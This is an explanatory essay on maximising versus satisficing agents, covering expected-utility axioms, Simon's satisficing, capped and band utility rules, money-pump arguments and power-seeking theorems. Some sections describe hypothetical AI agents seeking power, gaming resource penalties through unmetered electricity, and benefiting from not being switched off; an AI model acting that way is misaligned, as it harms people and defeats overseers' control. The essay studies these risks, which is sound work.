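# Maximisers and satisficers: formal models, and what physics and economics do to both

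## What maximising and satisficing mean

A maximiser is an agent that chooses the option it ranks highest, and a satisficer is one that accepts any option it counts as good enough. An agent here is anything that has goals and chooses between courses of action, such as a person, a firm or a program. Economists and psychologists have argued since the 1950s over which description fits humans. People who worry about powerful AI systems later adopted the terms, because a machine that tries to get as much of something as possible sounds more dangerous than one that tries to get enough of it.

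"Satisficer" has at least four formal meanings, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. Telling them apart takes a little mathematics, starting with how to represent preferences as numbers.

### Utility and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a finite list of options with no uncertainty, only the order of the numbers matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a utility function exists for these options if and only if the agent's preferences are complete (given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A).

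Knowing the order of outcomes from worst to best is not enough to compare gambles by their average utility. Suppose one coin flip gives a prize with utility 2 or 4, and another gives a prize with utility 0 or 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if only the order matters, we can relabel the 5 as a 10, and then the second has the higher average, 5 against 3. For averages to be meaningful, the utilities must measure how much better one outcome is than another.

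Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure this with lotteries. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer her either a certain holiday in Bangkok or a lottery between the other two, and adjust the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would do just as well.

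The expected utility of an option, written E[U], is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the strict sense, a maximiser is an agent that chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason to evaluate gambles by their average utility. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries obey four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, requires that when the agent ranks B between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent refuses every chance of it, however small. Many people deny that they would accept any risk of death for $10, but they accept the small risk of death in crossing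 a street to pick up a $10 bill.

The fourth axiom, independence, is the one people reliably break. It requires that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries leaves the preference between them unchanged. The economist Maurice Allais gave the famous counterexample in 1953. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. You can take $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 pay $2,500 and the other 66 pay $2,400. Many people take the sure money. If those last 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2,500. The change is the same for both options, so the switch violates independence, and no utility function over these sums of money yields both choices. It is still disputed whether the people are irrational or the axiom is too strong.

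So the theorem requires consistency across a very wide range of possible choices, but it requires much less than people often read into it. For example, the agent need not calculate anything. Another reference article, also titled *Decision Theory*, treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself, so rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise.

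The theorem also doesn't limit what the agent may want. An agent whose utility rises until there are nine paperclips and then stays flat satisfies all four axioms. The usual form of the theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes, so utility always has a maximum, and the theorem can't imply that an agent will always want more.

Rationality may also not require completeness. Many philosophers think a sensible person need not be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill in the missing comparisons without creating a contradiction. The theorem as stated does not cover agents with such gaps.

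The theorem is also limited in practice because it applies to lotteries with given odds, which a mountaineer wondering about the weather doesn't have. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a companion result that derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's own preferences.

### Simon's satisficer

Herbert Simon thought the classical theory of choice was too demanding. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he pointed out that the classical chooser must attach a pay-off to every possible outcome, put all the pay-offs in a single order and usually know the probabilities as well. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do this in choices of any complexity. He wanted a kind of rationality that an organism with limited information and computing power could practise.

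Simon's replacement first reduces the utility scale to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. He called the boundary between them the "aspiration level", a term he borrowed from psychologists. The agent looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. When it examines actions one at a time, it takes the first that qualifies and stops.

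A man selling his house might regard $15,000 as the least he will accept. One objection is that a two-valued scale misdescribes him, since he would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so a cut-off is the natural form for his policy. He also replied that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, a single step can be a fair approximation to his real utility curve. In an appendix, Simon showed how to compute the cut-offs that maximise the expected sale price, but the calculation requires virtually complete information about future offers, which a real seller lacks.

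Simon used chess to estimate how much work a player saves by looking for a good move instead of the best one. Sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for clearly won positions and checking the opponent's replies, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines. This was a rough estimate from two positions, and the method suits chess, which has many positions that a player can recognise as won.

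Nothing so far guarantees that a satisfactory option exists, so Simon let the aspiration level change. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, until something qualifies. A more persistent agent will keep its level and widen the search instead. Simon admitted that the principle was vague, but it matters for anyone who hopes to use satisficing as a restraint, because his kind of satisficer raises its aspiration level as it keeps succeeding, with no fixed ceiling.

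Simon also let the aspiration level have several parts. Someone comparing jobs can set separate minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and accept a job that meets them all, without deciding how much extra salary would make up for a worse climate. An agent like this doesn't need the complete preferences that the first axiom above requires.

Simon's 1955 paper was about the chooser, and his 1956 sequel was about the environment. In the sequel he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". He was describing creatures that cannot find the best option. Later writers on AI wanted a different kind of agent, one that could keep improving its result but doesn't.

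### Four rules under one name

The later discussion owes much of its vocabulary to a short post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, described an agent that values paperclips one for one and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. He distinguished this agent from one whose utility stops rising at a set level, and readers arguing in the comments brought in further variants. With Simon's rule added, there are four to keep apart:

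1. Search and stop. Examine options in some order and take the first satisfactory one. In Simon's strict version, every possible outcome of the option must reach the aspiration level.
2. Accept any option with E[U] ≥ c, where c is the target. This is Armstrong's satisficer.
3. Maximise E[min(U, c)]. This is capped utility: the agent counts paperclips up to c and ignores the rest, then picks the option with the highest average.
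4. Keep E[U] inside a band, so that an expected total can be too high as well as too low.

The second and third look nearly the same, but they differ in whether the agent averages first and then applies the limit, or applies the limit to each outcome and then averages. One of Armstrong's commenters showed how much the order matters with a gamble that has a probability of 10^-100 of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none. Its expected total is 10, so it meets a target of 9. If each outcome is capped at 9 instead, the 10^101 paperclips count as only 9, and the gamble's expected value is 9 × 10^-100, which is practically zero.

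Here is that gamble beside four others, with c = 9 and a band from 8 to 11:

| Option | Every outcome at least 9? | E[U] | E[U] ≥ 9? | E[min(U, 9)] | E[U] between 8 and 11? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | yes | 9 | yes | 9 | yes |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | no | 9 | yes | 8.1 | yes |
| 20 for certain | yes | 20 | yes | 9 | no |
| 90% chance of a million, otherwise none | no | 900,000 | yes | 8.1 | no |
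| 10^-100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | no | 10 | yes | 9 × 10^-100 | yes |

A plain maximiser would choose the fourth option. All five options satisfy Armstrong's agent, and its rule doesn't specify which to take. Armstrong accepted that such an agent needs a tie-breaker. Depending on the tie-breaker, it could behave as modestly as you like or exactly as a maximiser would, so you can predict very little about its behaviour from knowing only that it is a satisficer.

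The band rules out the million and the twenty, but it lets in the absurd gamble, because a band on the average puts no limit on how wild the individual outcomes are. (A designer could add a limit on the spread. That would be a different rule.)

On this menu, Simon's agent and the capped agent are satisfied with the same two options, the certain nine and the certain twenty. They behave differently if those options are removed. The capped agent is still a maximiser, so it compares the remaining options and picks whichever gives the best chance. If then offered a 95% chance of ten (worth 8.55 under the cap), it will switch to that, and later to a 99% chance. Simon's agent finds none of the remaining options satisfactory, so it lowers its standard or searches for more options, and stops at the first one that qualifies.

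A close variant of the third rule gives 1 to any outcome at or above the target and 0 to everything below. An agent that follows it is also an ordinary maximiser, because it maximises the probability of reaching the target. Offered eight paperclips for certain or a coin flip for nine, the capped agent takes the eight, since its expected score is 8 rather than 4.5. The all-or-nothing agent takes the coin flip, because eight is below the target and scores 0.

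The second and fourth rules are not utility maximisers in the sense of the theorem, because both break the independence axiom. In the discussion under his post, Armstrong dismissed the band as "just a utility maximiser with a bounded utility function". But if the band agent treats all options outside its band as equally bad, then zero paperclips for certain and twenty for certain are equally bad, while a coin flip between them has an expected total of ten, which is inside the band. Independence does not allow a mixture of two equally bad options to be better than both. Armstrong's own rule breaks the same axiom. A certain zero and a certain eight both miss its target of 9. Mixing each half and half with a certain twelve gives averages of 6 and 10, so the first mixture still misses the target and the second meets it. No assignment of utilities to outcomes reproduces either pattern.

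The agent still maximises a score if we give each whole gamble 1 when the rule accepts it and 0 when it doesn't. But every agent with a consistent ranking over a finite menu maximises some score in this sense, so knowing this doesn't help us predict how hard the agent will try. Much of the dispute over whether satisficers are "really" maximisers involves switching between these two senses of "maximise".

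### Three senses of "unbounded"

People also call maximisers "unbounded", and they mean at least three things by it.

The first is a utility function with no upper bound, such as one that adds a point for every paperclip, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory. For example, a game might award 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility and there is no last prize, so the total is infinite, and a maximiser would give up any finite amount of utility to play.

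The second is an unlimited appetite for resources. Capping utility does not by itself remove it. An agent with utility capped at nine paperclips that is 99.9% sure it has nine can still gain by becoming 99.99% sure, and in Armstrong's picture it ends up obsessively counting the ones it has. The gain is less than a hundredth of a paperclip, but that is enough if nothing else in the agent's utility function weighs against the effort. Utility can also be bounded without ever reaching its bound. With n paperclips, the function n/(n + 1) gives 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for ninety-nine, and stays below 1 however many there are. An agent with this utility function always wants another paperclip, though it has little interest in long shots at huge totals.

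The third sense is unlimited computation. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program consistent with its observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. It then works out which action leads to the highest expected total reward over its lifetime, assuming it will keep choosing this way. No physical machine can do this, because the sum runs over infinitely many programs and there is no general method for telling which of them will ever produce an output. But in Hutter's standard set-up each reward has a maximum and the lifetime is finite, so AIXI's total utility has a ceiling, which makes it bounded in the first sense though unbounded in the third. A simple thermostat-like program that added up points for ever would have unbounded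 utility but limited computation.

If an agent has finitely many options and a complete, transitive ranking of them, at least one option is best. This guarantees that a maximiser has a best option to choose, but it doesn't make the maximiser settle for less. With infinitely many options, there may be no best one. For example, if an agent can name any number and receive that many paperclips, a maximiser has no best answer, while a satisficer with a target of 9 can simply say "nine".

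A finite set of options guarantees only that a search through it will end. Simon's 10^24 chess variations are finite, but a machine checking a million of them every second would need about thirty billion years. The best option in a finite set can also be extreme. The table had only five options, and the maximiser chose the million. Mild optimisation, which means pursuing a goal without searching for extreme ways to improve the result further, has to come from how the agent chooses or from what it wants.

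### Three views

On one view, capable agents maximise, or behave much as if they did. Its defenders start from the kind of consistency that the four axioms describe, and add that an agent that settles for less passes up gains that it, or a rival, has reason to take. Armstrong's title reflects this view, since an agent that can rewrite itself may find that becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target.

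A second view derives from Simon's work. Choosing takes time, energy and information, and every real optimiser has to stop searching at some point. The perfect maximiser is therefore an idealisation, like AIXI, and a poor guide to what anyone will build or meet.

The third view, an engineer's, is that people can design capable agents that stop short of maximising, whatever such agents do by default. These agents can aim for a range of acceptable results, or pick at random from the better actions in a trusted set, as a design called the quantilizer does.

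## The view that capable agents maximise, or behave much as if they did

The case for this view comes mainly from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades. Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that self-improving machines would come to resemble the rational agents of economic theory. The argument for the view starts from consistency. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will supposedly accept a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss, and a capable agent won't let that happen.

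An agent can be perfectly consistent and still have a very modest goal, such as utility capped at nine paperclips. Defenders of the view therefore add that even a modest goal gives a maximiser reasons to keep going. A theorem published in 2022 extends part of the case to agents that don't maximise, including some satisficers.

### Trading in circles

Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. You then offer to swap the pineapple for onion, and after that the onion for mushroom, both for free, and she accepts each time. She now has the slice she started with and one penny less. If you repeat the trades, she loses another penny. Philosophers call this a money pump.

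Any consistent ordering of the three toppings would have saved her the penny, whichever she ranked first. Yudkowsky calls her behaviour a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the slice and the penny) does strictly better. Someone with circular preferences can lose money even without a swindler. *Coherence theorems*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, repeats Omohundro's example of a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will therefore waste a lot of money on taxis between them.

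The pizza example shows only that preferences shouldn't be circular. To get from an ordering to quantities, Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant would save one life for $1 million, and a dialysis machine would save three for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives with less money. If he never makes such a mistake, we can describe his choices with a single price per life. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse those that cost more. (Large options can cause slight exceptions, because the last one may not fit the budget.) He may never think of such a price, and might find the idea offensive.

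Utility generalises this price. An agent that trades apples, oranges and plums without ending up with needlessly little fruit acts as if each fruit had a fixed value. Similar arguments about bets are meant to show that the agent must also weight uncertain outcomes by something like probabilities. Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but adds that a very powerful AI might make only mistakes that humans can't spot, and would then look to us like a maximiser.

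### Whether a capable agent has to be consistent

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), objects to several parts of this argument. One objection is that no one has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) claims compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. This is odd, but it isn't a sure loss. The gap may not matter much, because Bales thinks we could assume continuity to keep the model simple.

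His more serious doubt is whether a capable agent would bother to make itself immune. To exploit an agent's circular preferences, someone has to know about them, want to use them and be able to supply the trades. A trader who has none of a rare mineral, for example, can't exploit circular preferences about it. Fraud and threats also work on perfectly consistent agents, so consistency is a poor defence against people who want to take advantage of an agent.

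Consistency also takes computation, and developers could put the same effort into making the agent better at something else. An AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor, because the successor would have to drop one of those preferences and might then spend resources acting against it.

Bales points to company boards as evidence that successful decision-makers can be inconsistent. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have consistent preferences, but a majority vote gives the board circular ones. Many boards vote by majority even though their companies operate in ruthless markets. Bales concludes that development and competition will probably push AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a real danger. This conclusion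 is reasonable but much weaker than the claim that capable agents will maximise.

His last objection is that the conclusion might be largely uninformative even if it were true. Imagine an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences seem circular, but we can also say that it values a banana at noon above an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock above a banana at one o'clock, and an apple at two o'clock above a carrot at two o'clock. Under that description, it maximises utility perfectly. We can describe any behaviour this way, including that of a machine that only twitches.

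A defender can reply that nobody has such strange utility functions in mind. If we assume that an agent cares only about how many paperclips exist at the end, the requirement to maximise does rule out a lot of behaviour. Bales accepts that restricting the utility function in ways like this makes the theory informative. But the prediction then depends on a claim about what the agent wants, which money pump arguments can't establish.

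### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), argues that people have misdescribed the theorems they cite. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. A commenter defending Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* replied that Yudkowsky never relied on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. That is a fair defence, since the essay is about trades rather than axioms, but the reply doesn't show that a capable agent must have complete preferences. Thornley argues separately that it need not.

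Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were exactly indifferent, it would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If the agent still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that it doesn't rank the two. The completeness axiom forbids such gaps.

A gap in an agent's preferences seems to make it exploitable. If it has the egg and a dollar, it might swap them for the album, since it prefers neither option. It might then swap the album for the egg alone, for the same reason. It would then have lost a dollar, even though it knew about both offers in advance.

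But the agent need not accept both swaps. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule of never choosing anything it ranks below an option it previously turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the agent will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He argues that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can think ahead. To do so, the rule would have to make the agent refuse one option because it ranks below an earlier one, and take another that ranks lower still. Both would then be worse than the option it had already turned down, and an agent that thinks ahead would have avoided that position.

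One reply is that the rule just fills in the missing preference. An agent that always refuses to swap the album for the bare egg behaves as if it preferred the album. But the rule requires this refusal only after the agent has given up the egg and the dollar. If the agent had found the album in the attic, it could swap it for the bare egg. No single ranking of the three options allows both trading the egg and the dollar for the album and trading the album for the bare egg. We could rank whole histories instead, but this brings back the problem that every behaviour maximises something.

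I think Thornley's argument, as far as it goes, succeeds in showing that an agent can avoid this money pump without having complete preferences. 

Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness does work when the aim is only to model behaviour, so the two critics disagree here. Either way, an agent with gaps in its preferences isn't necessarily mild, since it could have no ranking between eggs and albums and still always want more paperclips.

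Satisficers show the limits of the coherence argument. Armstrong's agent accepts any option with an expected total of at least nine paperclips. If it has twenty, a trader can persuade it to give them up one at a time for nothing in return, until it has nine and refuses to give up more. A maximiser would count this as a serious loss. But a strategy is dominated only if it loses something the agent cares about, and this agent doesn't care about the surplus.

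It can, however, end up with a gamble it would have refused. It accepts a coin flip between twelve paperclips and eight because the average, 10, meets its target. If the coin comes up eight, it has missed the target, as it would with zero. If it treats all misses alike, it will then give the eight away for nothing. In effect it has accepted a coin flip between twelve and zero, whose average of 6 is below its target. It could avoid this by sticking to its original plan, much as Thornley's agent does, or by switching to a capped utility function.

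### Painting one car pink

Arbital's *Mild optimization* explains why capping an agent's utility may not be enough to limit what it does, even if the agent is consistent and its goal is small. For example, an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise gets no extra utility from a second pink car. But like any all-or-nothing agent, it maximises its chance of reaching the target, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. It could add a second coat of paint, paint a spare car or build a better camera to check the colour. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars made success slightly more likely still, it would rank that plan highest.

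Arbital gives a condition under which an AI would never have enough energy. Whatever the AI can expect to achieve, there must be something it ranks higher that takes one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). Such an AI would use all the energy it could get, so the limit would have to come from physics.

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that has made its target of a million paperclips keeps counting them, like Armstrong's capped agent. It can always use more sensors and computers to check its work.

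Suppose the chance of failure starts at one in a thousand, and each extra unit of energy halves it. The first unit adds 0.0005 to the probability of success, and the tenth adds about 0.000001. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero.

The obvious objection is that effort usually uses up something of value. If the AI values each unit of energy at a millionth of a pink car, it will use nine units and stop, because the tenth would add slightly less value than it uses up. Extra effort can also make success less likely, because people may switch the AI off if it starts dismantling the neighbourhood to protect its car. Real machines also round off their probabilities, so at some point the calculated gain from more effort will be zero.

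These are good reasons to doubt that every capped maximiser would consume everything in reach. But a penalty for using resources only helps if it covers the right things, and the AI will try to minimise it just as hard as it tries to paint the car. If it is penalised only for using metered electricity, it has a reason to look for electricity without a meter. Arbital makes the same point about side effects, arguing that an AI that drives its measured impact as close to zero as possible is likely to break any measure with a subtle flaw. The danger of being switched off restrains only an AI that people can switch off.

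We could also use Armstrong's rule and let the AI accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It may then paint one car and stop, but it may also choose the plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success, with everything that plan involves, or perhaps rewrite itself as a maximiser. The pink-car argument gives it no reason to do either, so its behaviour depends on the tie-breaker it uses to choose among acceptable plans.

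### Instrumental convergence and the fruit example

Energy, computers and its own survival would help an AI whether it wants a pink car, a blue car or a million paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means serve very different goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Bostrom's 2012 statement that such means help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

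In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for agents that choose optimally. They showed that in many simple environments, most goals make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, then showed that the agent doesn't have to choose optimally. It is enough that changing the agent's goal parameter redirects its choices to correspondingly different outcomes, a property they call retargetability.

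For example, suppose a robot chooses between a cherry, an apple and a banana, which have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the choices of three kinds of robot for each of the six possible orders. The first maximises. The second is a satisficer that picks at random, with equal chances, from the fruits with a utility of at least 5. The third is a satisficer that looks at the cherry, then the apple, then the banana, and takes the first fruit with a utility of at least 5.

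| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Maximiser | Random satisficer | First-found satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | cherry | cherry or apple | cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | cherry | cherry or banana | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple | cherry or apple | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple | apple or banana | apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | banana | cherry or banana | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | banana | apple or banana | apple |

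The maximiser takes the cherry in two rows and an apple or a banana in the other four, which are two thirds of the utility functions. The random satisficer has an even chance of taking the cherry in four rows and no chance in the other two. Averaged over all six rows, it also takes an apple or a banana two thirds of the time. This average is the same for any threshold that at least one fruit reaches, because the draw depends only on the utilities and not on which fruit has them.

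The six rows form what Turner and Tadepalli call an orbit, the set of all utility functions you can make by shuffling the same numbers among the outcomes. When they write that an agent favours one set of outcomes over another "for most" permutations, they compare two counts within each orbit. The first is the number of utility functions that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set, here the apple and the banana. The second is the number that make it more likely to choose from the smaller set, here the cherry. The claim holds with a factor of n if the first count is at least n times the second in every orbit. Neither count includes utility functions that make the two choices equally likely.

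The theorem gives a condition under which this is true. For every utility function that makes the agent favour the smaller set, there must be n ways of shuffling it that make the agent favour the larger set instead. The shuffled functions must all be different, even when they come from different originals, and they must be functions the agent could have. The proof is then simple counting, since each function that makes the agent favour the smaller set has n of its own that make it favour the larger one.

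The random satisficer meets this condition with n = 2. It is more likely to take the cherry than the other two fruits combined only when the cherry alone reaches the threshold. If we swap the cherry's utility with the apple's, only the apple reaches it, and if we swap it with the banana's, only the banana does. With a threshold of 5, two fruits always qualify, so this never happens, but with a threshold of 8 the robot behaves exactly like the maximiser.

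### Which agents the theorem covers

The same reasoning applies to other agents whose choices depend only on expected utility, including one that draws at random from the options inside a band. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The reasoning applies to it too if the base distribution is uniform, because swapping the utilities of two fruits then swaps their chances of being picked.

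A different base distribution can change the result. Suppose the trusted distribution gives the cherry 98% and the other two fruits 1% each, and the quantilizer draws from the top half. Even if the cherry has the lowest utility, the other fruits fill only 2 of the 50 percentage points, so the robot still takes the cherry 96% of the time. It therefore favours the cherry however the utilities are shuffled. But if q is only 1%, the robot always takes the fruit with the highest utility, and the two-thirds result holds again. The protection comes from the base distribution and weakens as the quantilizer becomes more selective.

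Imitation falls outside the theorem because a pure imitator has no utility function to shuffle. If its teachers always took cherries, it takes cherries. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a decision-maker that isn't retargetable is one that always makes the same choice. You could still redirect an imitator by giving it different teachers, and if they seek power, it may do so too.

The last column of the table shows that some satisficers also escape. The first-found satisficer takes the cherry in four rows out of six, which reverses the maximiser's result. It looks at the cherry first whatever its goal is, and shuffling the utilities doesn't change that order. Taking the first acceptable option found is close to Simon's original rule, so satisficing can make a difference. A designer who wants a mild satisficer should give at least as much attention to how it picks among acceptable options as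 to where it sets the threshold.

### From fruit to survival

The theorem becomes worrying when the agent needs some power to reach the larger set of outcomes. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli let the player go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The arithmetic is the same as before, so most permutations lead the player to survive. If there were a million outcomes beyond the ghost instead of two, at least a million utility functions would lead a maximiser to survive for each one that led it to die.

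This assumes that the agent is competent enough to reach the outcome it picks. A player who presses buttons at random will probably die early, however many outcomes lie further on. Turner and Tadepalli therefore also consider agents that learn, using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game full of traps. The player has five possible first moves, one of which is climbing down. If a simple learning program tries the moves, estimates their rewards and picks the best, the theorem implies that it tends to choose one of the other four over climbing down, with a factor of 4.

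But suppose climbing down is the only way to stay alive. Most permutations of the utility function then lead to death if it assigns values to first moves, but to survival if it assigns values to where the player ends up later. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference themselves. We have to decide what the agent's goals are about before we can get a prediction from the theorem.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful general-purpose AI has to be able to pursue many different tasks. If so, the property that makes these systems useful could also make them tend to seek power. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it.

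### From counting goals to predicting them

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written two critiques of theorems like this one. The more recent paper mainly targets the 2021 theorem about optimal agents, though he expects many of his points to apply to its successors.

Thorstad first objects to the step from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it. In the theorems, having power means being well placed to reach many outcomes, and an AI could want this in order to save whales. A defender can reply that an agent with scruples also has a utility function, one that ranks robbery very low. That's true, but the argument then depends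 on how likely agents are to have such utility functions, and we can't learn that by counting permutations.

The counts also depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can wander around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. Similarly, if we list five varieties of cherry separately, a maximiser takes a cherry under five sevenths of the permutations.

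If we accept this result, we have an easy way to make AI systems retire. If we reject it because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's choices. A defender could say that the outcomes open to a working machine differ in ways that matter, while those in Dreamland don't. This seems right for an AI that cares about the outside world, but it assumes something about the AI's goals, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

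The theorem also requires that the agent could have the shuffled utility functions. This condition fails if designers can reliably rule out every goal that rewards seizing power. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Choosing a safe goal may still be very hard, but showing this requires a separate argument.

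Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn little about the values an agent is likely to have by shuffling the ones it has. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at -100, blackmailing her at -150 and murdering her at -500. There are 24 ways to shuffle these numbers, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value. We don't conclude that he was lucky not to become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign these values at random. Thorstad argues that the same is true of an AI that can learn about morality from reasonably good training data.

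The best reply applies the theorem to developers' mistakes. Developers don't choose goals at random, but they may fail to give an AI the goal they intended. If their mistakes have nothing to do with whether the resulting goal calls for power, more of them will produce goals that call for it, because there are more such goals. The argument depends on training going wrong in this way, which Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to have shown. They also note that a trained system may not adopt its reward function as its goal.

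Thorstad offers some evidence that mistakes will be milder than this. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what a system trained to pursue a goal over many steps would do when nobody points out that the plan is terrible.

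## The view that the cost of choosing limits every real optimiser

The coherence arguments mostly leave out the cost of choosing. Simon's successors in economics, computer science and psychology include it, and conclude that a real agent's best policy is usually to stop searching before it has found the best option. Psychologists who explain human thinking this way call their approach resource rationality.

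Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope choosing an escape route from a predator. If it considered every route, it would probably be eaten before it found the best one. The same reasoning applies to machines, since every decision-maker is a physical system and, as *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) points out, can't search forever. On this view, agents may want as much as any maximiser does, but they behave like satisficers because they would lose more than they gained by thinking longer.

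### When to stop looking

Suppose a woman is selling a house and receives offers one at a time. Each offer costs her c to obtain and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, in some unit of money. She knows all this and can collect as many offers as she is willing to pay for.

Let v be the most she can expect to make, after costs, before she has seen any offers. If she pays for an offer and turns it down, the money is gone and the next offer is as unpredictable as the first, so she can again expect to make v from then on. She should therefore accept any offer of at least v and refuse anything lower.

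*Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on problems of this kind, shows how to find v. If X is the next offer, she will end up with either X or v, whichever is higher, and will have paid c for the look. Therefore v = E[max(X, v)] − c, which we can rearrange as

E[max(X − v, 0)] = c.

In words, the amount by which one more offer can be expected to beat the threshold must equal the cost of getting it. An offer beats v with probability 1 − v, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − v)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives (1 − v)²/2 = c, so v = 1 − √(2c). (If c is more than 1/2, v is negative and she should take the first offer.)

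At a cost of 0.02 per look, the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five is good enough, so she needs five looks on average. She sells for 0.9 on average and spends 0.1 on looking, which leaves 0.8, the same as the threshold. At a cost of 0.0002, the threshold is 0.98 and she needs fifty looks on average. Being able to go back to earlier offers wouldn't help her, because she would already have accepted any worth going back to.

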